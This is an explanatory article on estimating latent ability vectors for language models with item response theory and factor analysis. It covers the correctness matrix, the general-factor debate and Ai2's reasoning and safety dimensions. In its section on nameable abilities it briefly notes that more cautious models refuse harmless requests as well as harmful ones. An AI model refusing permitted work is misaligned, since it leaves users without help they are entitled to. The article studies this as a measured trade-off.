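# Latent ability vectors for language models, learned from correct and incorrect answers

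## The correctness matrix and the models fitted to it

An ability vector is a short list of numbers that represents what one language model can do. To compute these vectors, researchers give the same questions to many language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), mark each answer right or wrong, and search for a few numbers per model and a few per question that together reproduce the marks. The method comes from educational testing, where psychologists have long used it to estimate students' abilities. An ability vector describes a language model in more detail than one overall score and is much shorter than the full list of answers. It might also help predict how the model will do on questions it hasn't been asked yet.

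Researchers start from the same kind of table and closely related formulas, but they disagree about what the resulting numbers measure. Some find one general ability behind nearly all the differences between models. Others find a few abilities that they can name. A third group treats the vector as a position in a learned geometry, where a model's ability depends on the question. A fourth group thinks the numbers mostly reflect the tests and the pool of models chosen.

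### A table of ones and zeros

The table has one row per model and one column per question, with a 1 for a correct answer and a 0 for an incorrect one. This is the correctness matrix. Each question or task is an *item*, and a published collection of items is a benchmark. Here is an invented matrix with four models and six items:

| | Maths 1 | Maths 2 | Maths 3 | Law 1 | Law 2 | Law 3 | Average |
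|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

A and B have the same average, so the average can't show that B is the better choice for a question about contracts. Averaging also counts every item equally, even though all four models pass Maths 1, while Maths 3 separates A from the other three. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) point out in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* that items every system gets right, or every system gets wrong, don't help determine which system is better. Many published comparisons keep only one average per benchmark, which gives a score matrix with models as rows and benchmarks as columns. A score matrix would still show that A is better at maths, but not whether A failed the hard law items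 or an odd selection of easy ones.

Real matrices are large and often have many more items than models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, lists 48 models by 12,257 items for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 134 by 500 for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems to repair. Each row in SWE-bench Verified is a language model together with the program that controls it, so any ability estimated from that row partly reflects the program. Some matrices also have empty cells. LiveCodeBench, a growing collection of contest programming problems, has only 88.8% of its cells filled, because older models were tested only on the earlier problems. Newer models tend to be more capable, so the missing cells are not random.

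### One ability per model

Item response theory (IRT) is the family of statistical models that educational testers fit to such tables. Its standard formula for a single ability is the two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability, so σ(0) is 0.50, σ(2) is 0.88 and σ(−2) is 0.12. Each language model has one number, its ability θ, and each item has two, its difficulty b and its discrimination a. The difficulty is the ability at which a model has a one-half chance of answering correctly. The discrimination sets how fast that chance rises with ability around that point. Suppose an item has b = 0 and two models have abilities of 1 and −1. If a = 3, their chances are 0.95 and 0.05, and the item separates them almost every time. If a = 0.3, their chances are 0.57 and 0.43, and a single answer does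 very little to tell them apart.

The ability scale has no natural zero or unit, so analysts usually set the mean ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. An ability of 1.2 then means 1.2 standard deviations above the average test-taker in the pool, so the value depends on who is in the pool.

Two variants of the formula are common. The Rasch model sets a = 1 for every item, so items differ only in difficulty. The three-parameter model adds a minimum probability of a correct answer to account for lucky guesses, around 0.25 for a question with four options.

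Of these formulas, only the Rasch model lets us average a row without losing information about the language model's ability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, proves this. When all items discriminate equally, the number correct is the only feature of the answers that is combined with θ in the row's probability, so *which* items a model passed doesn't affect its ability estimate. Under the 2PL, each correct answer is weighted by its item's discrimination. Suppose two models answer the same two items, with a = 2 and a = 0.5, and each passes a different one. Their averages are equal, but the model that passed the first item gets the higher ability estimate.

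Under the 2PL, the log-odds of success, log(p / (1 − p)), equal a(θ − b), so the gap in log-odds between models A and B on any item is a(θ_A − θ_B). As long as a is positive, that gap has the same sign on every item, so the model more likely to pass one item is more likely to pass all of them. A negative a would reverse the order on that item, but it would also mean that abler models fail the item more often, usually because the item is faulty. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a screen for items that correlate negatively with the rest of a test; in its best case, human experts confirmed 42 of the 50 most suspicious items as invalid. Analysts therefore commonly require the discrimination a to be zero or positive.

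### Several abilities per model

A model that is good at maths and a model that is good at law do not obey that rule. Multidimensional IRT (MIRT) makes room for them by replacing the single ability with a vector:

P(correct) = σ(a·θ + d)

Here θ = (θ₁, θ₂, …) is the model's ability vector, and a = (a₁, a₂, …) contains the item's loadings, which measure how strongly the item depends on each dimension. The product a·θ is the weighted sum a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + …, and d is an intercept that is higher for easier items. With one dimension and d = −ab, the formula reduces to the 2PL.

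Let the first dimension be maths and the second law. Model A has θ = (2, 0) and model B has θ = (0.5, 1.5). Question 1 is pure maths, with a = (1, 0). Question 2 is mostly law with a little arithmetic, a = (0.2, 1). Both have d = −0.5. For A on question 1 the weighted sum is 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 − 0.5 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) = 0.82. The other cells follow in the same way:

| | Question 1: log-odds | Question 1: chance | Question 2: log-odds | Question 2: chance |
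|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.5 | 0.82 | −0.1 | 0.48 |
| Model B | 0.0 | 0.50 | 1.1 | 0.75 |

A leads on question 1 and B leads on question 2. A single ability with positive discriminations cannot produce this pattern, because question 1 would require θ_A > θ_B and question 2 would require θ_B > θ_A.

The table shows probabilities, but a correctness matrix holds only ones and zeros. Even if performance depended on only one ability, the weaker model would sometimes, by chance, pass an item that the stronger one failed. Evidence for a second dimension therefore has to come from a pattern over many items or from repeated runs. Researchers can ask a language model the same question a hundred times and estimate its chance of success directly, which wouldn't work with a student, who would remember the question.

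In *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt*, Briggs draws each item's loadings as an arrow in the ability space. The arrow's length shows how sharply the item discriminates, and its direction shows which mixture of abilities the item measures. Question 2's arrow has length √(0.2² + 1²) ≈ 1.02 and points about 11 degrees away from the law axis. All models with the same chance of passing this question lie on a straight line at right angles to the arrow.

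### Factor analysis and matrix factorisation

MIRT is a form of factor analysis, the older method of explaining the correlations among many scores by a few unobserved variables. Factor analysis models a continuous score y as y = d + a·θ + ε, where ε is random error. *Estimation Methods for Item Factor Analysis* (Chen and Zhang, 2020) derives MIRT from this equation. If each cell of the correctness matrix records only whether an unobserved score of this form is above zero, and the errors follow a logistic distribution, the chance of a 1 is exactly σ(a·θ + d). Researchers who run a factor analysis on a score matrix and those who fit MIRT to a correctness matrix are therefore both looking for a few unobserved variables that explain the results, and both call the coefficients in a "loadings". If nearly all tests load positively on one dimension, they call it a general factor.

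Machine-learning researchers call this structure low-rank matrix factorisation. If the log-odds of all cells are put into one table, MIRT with K dimensions models that table as the product of two thin ones, a table of ability vectors with K columns and a table of loadings with K columns, plus a constant for each item. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, write the 2PL in this way and fit it as a factorisation problem. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, collected the answers of 65 language models to 109,564 items, about 7.1 million cells. Two-dimensional MIRT would describe that table with roughly 329,000 numbers, of which only 130 would belong to the models.

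Film recommendation works on the same principle, with viewers as rows, films as columns and most cells empty. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *Item Response Theory* that a recommender system only has to fill the empty cells correctly, whereas a psychologist wants to interpret the numbers for persons and items. Ability vectors for language models serve both purposes, but correct predictions are not enough to establish an interpretation, because rotating the axes of the ability space and of the loadings together leaves every prediction unchanged.

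### Finding the numbers

Nobody observes θ, a or d. The usual way to estimate them is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed table as probable as possible. If p is the predicted chance of a correct answer in some cell, that cell contributes p when it holds a 1 and 1 − p when it holds a 0. The likelihood of the table is the product over all cells. Taking the logarithm and flipping the sign turns this product into a sum to minimise:

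loss = −Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

This is the binary cross-entropy, the loss used to train most yes-or-no classifiers. In the worked example, the formula gives A a 0.82 chance of answering question 1 correctly. The cell adds 0.20 to the loss if A answers correctly and 1.70 if it doesn't.

Multiplying the cell probabilities together is valid only under *local independence*, which means that a model's answers to different items are independent given its ability. Items can still be strongly correlated, as long as ability accounts for the correlation. The assumption fails when items share something that θ leaves out, such as a reading passage or the worked examples at the top of a prompt. A model that misreads a passage may get all ten questions about it wrong. The formula has no term for the passage, so the fit may use a spare dimension to capture its effect, and that dimension would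 then reflect how the test was put together. Lalor and colleagues checked for this by looking for leftover correlation between pairs of items, and removed the items that showed it. The likelihood also treats the rows as independent, which is doubtful for language models because many are adapted from the same few base models.

In practice the search often alternates between two steps until the loss stops falling. With the item numbers held fixed, estimating one model's θ is an ordinary logistic regression of its answers on the loadings. With the abilities held fixed, each item becomes a small regression of its own. The problem has many local optima, so Chen and Zhang advise choosing a good starting point. The main alternative treats abilities as random draws from a bell curve and averages over them while estimating the items. That approach has the better classical theory, but its standard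 algorithm becomes barely practical beyond about five dimensions. Large tables are difficult even with one dimension. When Qu and colleagues tried a widely used package of this type on six benchmarks with 2,211 models each, it failed to converge on four of them.

If a model passes every item, a higher θ always makes its row more probable, so the estimate grows without limit. A prior prevents this. The usual choice is a standard normal distribution for each ability, which adds ½‖θ‖² to the loss and pulls estimates towards zero, as in L2 regularisation. With this prior, a model that passes five items, each with a = 1 and b = 0, has an estimated ability of about 1.18, and a model that passes fifty such items has an estimated ability of about 2.82. The prior matters most when there are few answers. Krumdick and colleagues make use of this when they place a new model, by giving its prior the mean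 and covariance of the ability vectors they have already fitted.

The shape of the matrix limits how well these methods can work. Human testing typically has many people and few items, while a correctness matrix for language models may have a hundred thousand items and a few dozen models. Each model's abilities are then estimated from a great many answers, but each item's loadings are estimated from only about 65. Chen and Zhang report a theorem, for a broad class of these formulas, that the average squared error in the predicted probabilities shrinks in proportion to one over the number of models or the number of items, whichever is smaller. Under that guarantee, adding items helps little once there are fewer models than items.

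### Who decides what the dimensions are, and how they combine

An analyst can estimate all the loadings from the data or restrict some of them beforehand. In exploratory fitting, every item may load on every dimension, and the analyst tries to name the dimensions afterwards by reading the items that load heavily together. In confirmatory fitting, the analyst first writes a Q-matrix, a table with a 1 wherever an item requires an ability and a 0 elsewhere, and fixes the loading at zero wherever the Q-matrix has a 0. In the Q-matrix for the invented table of six items, the three maths items would have a 1 under maths only, while a law item about calculating damages might have a 1 under both maths and law. Confirmatory dimensions are named in advance, but how well the names fit depends on the analyst's judgement of what each item requires.

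A separate choice concerns how abilities combine. The MIRT formula above is *compensatory*, because it adds the abilities up and a surplus in one can make good a shortage in another. Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi (2025), in *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT*, give an example where that seems wrong. Solving x/5 + 3/10 = 2x takes skill with fractions and skill with equations, and a student who has only one of them is stuck. *Non-compensatory* formulas, which go back to work by Sympson in 1978 and Whitely in 1980, express this "and" by multiplying:

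P(correct) = σ(a₁(θ₁ − b₁)) × σ(a₂(θ₂ − b₂)) × …

In the two-model example, the formulas give different results for an item that draws equally on both abilities, with every a equal to 1 and no difficulty terms. Both models have a total ability of 2, so the compensatory formula gives each a 0.88 chance of answering correctly. The non-compensatory formula gives A 0.88 × 0.50 = 0.44 and B 0.62 × 0.82 = 0.51. Under this formula, improving at maths alone cannot raise A's chance above 0.50.

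Tamano and colleagues review earlier simulation studies in which choosing the wrong form did little harm on average, especially when the abilities were highly correlated. The errors fall mainly on test-takers with uneven skills. When the true process is non-compensatory and the analyst fits the compensatory formula, people who are strong in one skill and weak in the other are underestimated, especially on their stronger skill. People near the middle on both are slightly overestimated. A specialised language model also has uneven skills, so fitting the wrong form would give it a misleading ability vector.

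Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two forms on language models in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They gave eleven models 1,040 planning problems of eight types, such as working out which actions are possible in a given situation or whether a goal can be reached. They varied how much reasoning each model could do, and counted each combination of model and condition as a separate test-taker. A two-dimensional non-compensatory formula predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 84.7% for both a one-dimensional formula and a two-dimensional compensatory one. They conclude that planning depends on two abilities and that strength in one cannot fully offset weakness in the other.

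The second half of that conclusion has less support than the comparison suggests. Their compensatory formula has no loadings and simply adds up a model's abilities and subtracts the item's difficulty. Because the sum of the abilities is a single number, the formula can express only what a one-dimensional Rasch model can, so it could not have done better. Huang and colleagues did not test the ordinary MIRT formula, in which loadings differ between items. They also cite AIC and BIC, two criteria that penalise a statistical model for each extra parameter, and both favour the two-dimensional non-compensatory form. But the gap between the published AIC and BIC values corresponds to a sample size of nine in the BIC formula. With ten or more, the same likelihoods would put one dimension ahead on BIC. The gain on held-out answers is modest, but it is the firmer result.

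### From students to language models

The idea of explaining test results by unobserved variables dates from 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed a factor model of intelligence. According to Chen and colleagues, Lawley developed early versions of IRT in the 1940s, Georg Rasch published his model in 1960, and a 1968 book by Lord and Novick set out the general framework, with Birnbaum contributing the two- and three-parameter formulas. IRT now underlies large school surveys such as PISA and is used in tests such as the TOEFL, the GRE and the SAT.

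In 2016, Lalor and colleagues applied IRT to language processing, and they believed they were the first to do so. They had about 1,000 crowd workers label each of two sets of 90 sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They fitted the item parameters to these human answers, which let them place a computer system on the human ability scale. They found that high accuracy did not always mean a high ability score.

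In later work, each row of the matrix represents a system. *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (2021) proposed a leaderboard based on systems' latent skill and items' latent difficulty, and used it to rank systems and find annotation errors. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021) applied IRT to the answers of 18 language models on 29 datasets to learn which datasets could still distinguish between strong models. It found that SNLI, the source of the 2016 items, could no longer distinguish between them.

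### Three tests of generalisation

An isolated missing entry in the table is easy to predict if the model has answered other items and other models have answered this one. θ, a and d are then all known, and the prediction is σ(a·θ + d). Three harder tests remove some of that information.

- **New questions.** If no model has answered an item, it has no loadings. They have to come from somewhere else, usually from the text of the question.
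- **New benchmarks.** A whole block of columns is missing, and the items in it may call on abilities that the earlier items barely touched.
- **New models.** A whole row is missing. The usual remedy is to collect a few answers from the model, hold the item numbers fixed and estimate its θ.

Krumdick and colleagues combine the last two. They fit the formula to the answers of 55 models, then use some answers from ten other models to predict how those ten will do, first on further items from the same tasks and then on tasks from which none of the ten models' answers were used. The 55 models had already answered every item, so the loadings were known and the tasks were new only to the ten. Prediction is harder on a benchmark that no model has taken, because the items' parameters are also unknown.

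## The view that one general ability explains most differences

The simplest account of a correctness matrix is that some language models are better than others at nearly everything. In MIRT terms, ability vectors may have several dimensions, but the models all lie close to one line through the ability space, and a model's position along that line predicts most of its scores. Proponents of this view accept that models have particular strengths but think those strengths are small compared with the gap between weak and strong models.

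Language models that score high on one benchmark tend to score high on the others. Psychologists call this pattern a *positive manifold*, and Spearman's factor model was an attempt to explain it in people. Most of the evidence for one general ability in language models comes from matrices of benchmark scores, where averaging over items may already have hidden some differences.

### From three factors to one

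The first factor analysis of language models seemed to count against a single general ability. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad collection of tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors explained 82% of the variance, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). They concluded that language models have more than one ability.

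However, their method allowed the factors to correlate. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, but the latter two correlated at only 0.22. A general factor above these three can account for their correlations. Its loadings would be √(0.51 × 0.43 / 0.22) ≈ 1.00 on comprehension, 0.51 on reasoning and 0.43 on language modelling, so it would be almost the same as comprehension. The data are therefore compatible with a general ability, but they can't support a much stronger conclusion, because with 29 models the fit was poor and the 95% interval for the lowest correlation ran from −0.14 to 0.53.

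Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger pool. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), they started with 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download, and removed redundant ones until 591 were left. They specified their factors in advance, taking them from a theory of human intelligence that includes factors such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. These factors did not produce an acceptable statistical model. A model did fit when it had one general factor, on which every test loaded, and a second factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. The subtitle of Ilić and Gignac's paper leaves open whether this factor indicates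 intelligence or achievement, which in psychology usually means what someone has learned, as opposed to how well they cope with new problems.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used principal component analysis (PCA), a relative of factor analysis that has no error term. PCA forms weighted sums of the benchmark scores, called components. The first component retains as much of the variance as a single sum can, and each later one retains as much as possible of what remains. For 77 base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions, three components explained about 97% of the variance in eight benchmarks. The first was a weighted average of all the benchmarks and explained nearly 80% by itself. The second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mainly programming.

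Ruan and colleagues then compared these components with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training a model. They looked within families, such as the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, and found that

S ≈ u log C + v

Here S is the model's list of component scores, C is its training compute, and u and v are constants for each family. This straight line explained more than 90% of the variance in the first component in every family, and it generally held for the other two components as well. So as a developer scales up a family, its models move nearly along one line. The lines for different families can point in different directions because u can differ between families.

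The name "observational scaling laws" comes from using the component scores in place of compute to forecast performance on harder tasks. Ruan and colleagues used results from models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent. The forecast drew on several components, and they found that programming mattered most, so it isn't evidence for a single ability.

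### What "75% of the variance" means

Studies of recent models and harder benchmarks find similar results. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) ran a factor analysis of 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks, using data from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. They kept one factor, which explained 75% of the variance.

That percentage comes straight from the loadings. Factor analysts first rescale each benchmark so that its scores have a variance of 1. The square of a benchmark's loading is then the share of its variance that the factor explains:

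| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading | Loading squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 0.943 | 0.89 |
| LiveCodeBench | contest programming | 0.926 | 0.86 |
| SciCode | programming for research | 0.922 | 0.85 |
| AA-LCR | reasoning over long texts | 0.875 | 0.77 |
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 0.870 | 0.76 |
| IFBench | following instructions | 0.861 | 0.74 |
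| Terminal-Bench | tasks at a command line | 0.834 | 0.70 |
| MMLU-Pro | broad knowledge | 0.825 | 0.68 |
| τ-bench | serving a user with software tools | 0.818 | 0.67 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions in many fields | 0.768 | 0.59 |

The squared loadings add up to 7.50 out of a possible 10, so the factor explains 75% of the variance. If there is only one factor, the correlation between any two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings, which is 0.87 for GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench and 0.63 for τ-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. If the actual correlations were far from these products, a second factor would be needed.

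Haznitrama and colleagues decided to keep one factor by *parallel analysis*, a method that John Horn published in 1965. It compares the real table with tables of random numbers:

1. Compute the correlations between the benchmarks, and from them the eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the amount of variance along one direction, in units of one benchmark, so the eigenvalues of ten benchmarks add up to ten.
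2. Fill a table of the same size with random numbers and compute its eigenvalues. The columns have nothing to do with each other, but some will correlate by chance. With 156 rows and ten columns, this pushes the largest eigenvalue up to between 1.4 and 1.5.
3. Repeat this many times and average the results, to get a typical largest eigenvalue, a typical second-largest, and so on.
4. Keep each direction in the real data whose eigenvalue is higher than its random counterpart, and stop at the first one that falls short.

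In this standard form, the method easily misses small dimensions once the first one is large. If the first eigenvalue is at least 7.5, the other nine add up to at most 2.5, and the second would need to be about 1.3 to be kept. Suppose two of the ten benchmarks also depended on another ability, which explained all the variance that the general factor leaves unexplained in them. At about 0.25 per benchmark, its eigenvalue would be only about 0.5. Keeping one factor therefore means that no second dimension is large across these ten benchmarks, but an ability that only two of them test could go unnoticed.

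Other tables don't always give a single factor. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024) introduced a Danish benchmark with eight tasks and analysed it alongside four existing leaderboards. The largest factor accounted for between 77% and 97% of the variance in all five, but parallel analysis gave one factor for the Danish benchmark and two for each leaderboard.

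The percentages also depend on the method. For the Danish benchmark, the first dimension explains 75% of the variance by PCA and 93% by factor analysis, most likely because the second figure is a share of only the variance that the tasks have in common. A share of common variance can't be compared with the 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues report, which is a share of all the variance.

### One scale for every model

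The best-known application of this view is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, which gives each model one number. Its formula is essentially the two-parameter logistic (2PL) model, with benchmarks in place of items and average scores in place of single answers. Models don't all have to take the same benchmarks, because Epoch AI infers the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models that took more than one. It sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

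The index is mainly useful for comparing models released years apart. Old benchmarks are too easy for new models and new ones are too hard for old models, so no single benchmark covers the whole period. Epoch AI also uses the method to look for times when progress sped up. One number describes a specialised model poorly, and Epoch AI warns that such a model may score low even if it is very capable in its own field.

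Epoch AI argues for a single scale because a benchmark's subject seems to have little effect on how models rank. Across 17 benchmarks, it found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If mathematics and programming were largely separate abilities, we would expect a much wider gap between the same-category and different-category correlations.

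The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that two ten-point gains on such an index, made at different times, may be improvements of different sizes. It compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't really the same gain as going from 115 to 130, because the spacing comes from the assumptions of the statistical model. This objection applies less to the ranking of the models than to the distances between them.

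In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI looked for a second dimension in its own data by running a PCA on benchmarks created since 2023. The first component explains about half the variance and has positive weights on the benchmarks that contribute most to it. The second component is only borderline significant by parallel analysis. It has positive weights on benchmarks where a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights on video understanding, visual prediction and the hardest mathematics. It is nicknamed "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

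The first component's share here, half, is well below the 75% to 80% in the other studies, perhaps partly because these benchmarks are more varied. Epoch AI also filled the table's many gaps with scores from the five most similar models. This tends to make a table look more regular than it is, so it could just as easily have strengthened the first component as weakened it.

### Why a large first factor doesn't settle the matter

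If p benchmarks all correlate with each other at r, the first component's share of the variance is exactly

r + (1 − r)/p

If every pair among ten benchmarks correlates at r = 0.72, the first factor accounts for about 75% of the variance. A large first factor therefore describes the positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations among benchmarks, but doesn't explain it.

A general ability could explain why language models' abilities are correlated, but so could developers' budgets. Suppose there are ten abilities, and training a model on one never helps with the others, but developers with larger budgets do more work on all ten. If budget accounts for 80% of the variance in each ability and the remaining variance is independent, every pair of abilities correlates at 0.80, and the first component explains 82% of the total variance. A factor analyst would then find a strong general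 factor even though no model has a general ability.

Epoch AI calls this second possibility the "contingent" world, in contrast to a "deep" world where a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. It acknowledges that benchmark scores look much the same in both, but takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and agents, and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

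Differences in release date can make scores correlate, just as differences in budget can. In a school with pupils from six to sixteen, reading and sprinting will correlate strongly because older children are better at both. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* similarly warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks that cover long periods will show higher correlations. Shared training data also contributes, because models adapted from the same base model inherit its strong or weak results across all tasks.

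### Taking out model size

Kearns tried to separate scale from ability, which is a question of *construct validity*, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The data were the scores of 4,395 models from a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles about logic, language and common sense. Kearns first predicted each subtask's scores from the logarithm of the model's size in parameters, then correlated the parts of the scores that size did not predict.

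After controlling for model size, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34. Size thus accounts for about a quarter of the average correlation, and most of the positive manifold remains.

Kearns nevertheless concludes from a second analysis that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for scale. In an ordinary five-factor model, one factor accounts for 72% of the variance that the subtasks share, and log size explains 47% of the differences between language models on that factor. Kearns then made the factors depend on log size and applied a logit transformation (the inverse of σ) to stretch out the scores near the top and bottom of the range. With these changes, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%, so no single factor dominated.

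However, Kearns also fitted the transformed scores without size, and the three shares were 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation therefore removed the dominant factor, and adding size changed almost nothing. An even split wouldn't rule out a general ability, because Kearns allowed the factors to correlate. A general factor could still explain those correlations, as it could in the data of Burnell and colleagues.

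The other results are mixed. Including size improved the model's AIC and BIC, but slightly worsened the measures of fit that don't penalise extra parameters the same way. Kearns also used the factors to predict subtasks left out of the fit. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a PCA in the style of Ruan and colleagues. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single subtask.

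However, parameter count is a crude measure of scale. It leaves out how much text a model was trained on and how efficiently its family turns compute into ability. Ruan and colleagues found that this efficiency varies a good deal between families. Some of the remaining 0.48 may therefore be due to scale, or to release date. Kearns's data show that size alone doesn't explain the general factor, but they don't show how much a fuller measure of scale would explain.

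### What holders of the view can reply

One reply is that scale and general ability are compatible explanations. If more compute makes a model better at everything, it may do so by increasing a general ability. Burnell and colleagues mention a parallel in biology, where studies have linked brain size to intelligence, but that link doesn't show that intelligence is only a proxy for brain size. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out ten separate abilities, since compute that improved all ten would produce the same correlation with scale.

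The way models improved gives better support for this view. According to Epoch AI, early large language models learned to predict the next word on fairly unselected web text, then outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks without developers training them for each task separately. This suggests that a general ability produced the gains. It is less clear that today's progress works the same way, because developers now invest heavily in specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries.

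Someone who only wants to rank models doesn't need to know whether they have a general ability. As long as developers keep improving everything at once, one number will go on predicting most benchmark scores either way. Its predictions may become less accurate when a developer changes one thing and leaves the rest. In the data of Burnell and colleagues, for example, models that had undergone instruction tuning, which trains a model to respond to requests, tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting the next word (−0.50). A single ability can't rise and fall at the same time, so it can't explain both differences. This exception is limited, though, because instruction tuning deliberately moves a model away from plain next-word prediction, and few people choose a model for that.

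Epoch AI suggests a more direct test, which is to check whether a benchmark that measures something unusual, and that developers haven't trained for, still correlates with general capability. Haznitrama and colleagues come close to this with three tests adapted from neuropsychology, which cover abstract patterns, keeping track of hidden objects, and noticing when a rule has changed. Across ten models, the average result correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks, which is roughly what we would expect if there were a general ability. One version of the pattern test, in which the model sees the puzzle as an image, correlated at only 0.09. With ten models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the low correlation could be a real exception to the general factor or due to chance.

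## The view that a few nameable abilities are needed

A single ability score can't represent a trade-off. When developers make a language model more cautious, it usually refuses more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, so it improves on one kind of test and gets worse on another. Researchers who favour a few nameable abilities think most differences between models fall along a handful of dimensions that people can understand. If they are right, developers could use an ability vector to see what to fix, and customers could use it to find a model that refuses harmful requests but still answers harmless ones.

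Fitting more dimensions and checking whether predictions improve can show that one ability isn't enough. It is harder to show that a dimension is named correctly, because more than one name may fit the items or benchmarks that load most heavily on it. Stronger evidence for a name would be that a model's position on the dimension changes when, and only when, the named ability changes.

### General reasoning and safety

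Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) looks for such dimensions without choosing them beforehand. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, fitted MIRT to the answers of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six benchmarks test reasoning, and the other ten come from the safety suite for Ai2's Olmo 3 models. The fit used no information about what each benchmark was supposed to measure. Two dimensions dominated, and both reappeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis.

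Ai2 calls the two abilities general reasoning and safety. It based the names on how closely each ability score correlates with a model's average score on each benchmark. The table shows these correlations across the 100 models. Ai2's safety scores are lower for safer models, but the direction of an axis is arbitrary, so the table reverses the sign of that column.

| Benchmark | What it tests | General reasoning | Safety |
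|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | broad knowledge | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| BBH | puzzles about logic and language | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| IFEval | following instructions | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| MuSR | reasoning about long stories | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| WildJailbreak | harmful and harmless requests in disguise | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| JailbreakTrigger | attempts to get round safeguards | 0.27 | 0.91 |
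| Do-Anything-Now | attempts to get round safeguards | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| HarmBench | harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| StrongReject | harmful requests | −0.16 | 0.84 |
| WildGuardTest | harmful requests | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| XSTest | harmful requests and harmless lookalikes | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| ToxiGen | toxic language about groups of people | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| BBQ | social stereotypes | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | −0.21 |

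The most informative results are exceptions such as BBQ, a safety benchmark whose scores follow general reasoning. One of its questions is about a grandson and grandfather trying to book an Uber, and the model has to keep track of who is who and use only the evidence given. A model may therefore score low because it reasons poorly, even if it has no bias against old people.

WMDP tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that could help someone do harm, and a model scores well by refusing or failing to provide it. More capable models know more, so they score worse, which explains the correlation of −0.89 with capability. Good scores among these models therefore mostly reflect a lack of knowledge, and their correlation with safety isn't significant.

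Ai2 also found differences between questions in the same benchmark that a score matrix would not show. In WildJailbreak, 250 of the 2,250 prompts are harmless, and success on these is more closely related to general reasoning than to safety. HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted text, such as the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", and these depend much less on the safety dimension than its other questions.

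The correlations overstate the evidence a little, because Ai2 estimated the ability scores from the same answers that make up the benchmark averages. If Ai2 used all of the about 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, they are roughly a third of the data, and the correlation of 0.97 is partly a correlation of MMLU-Pro with itself. BBQ and WMDP are better evidence, since nobody included them in the collection to measure reasoning.

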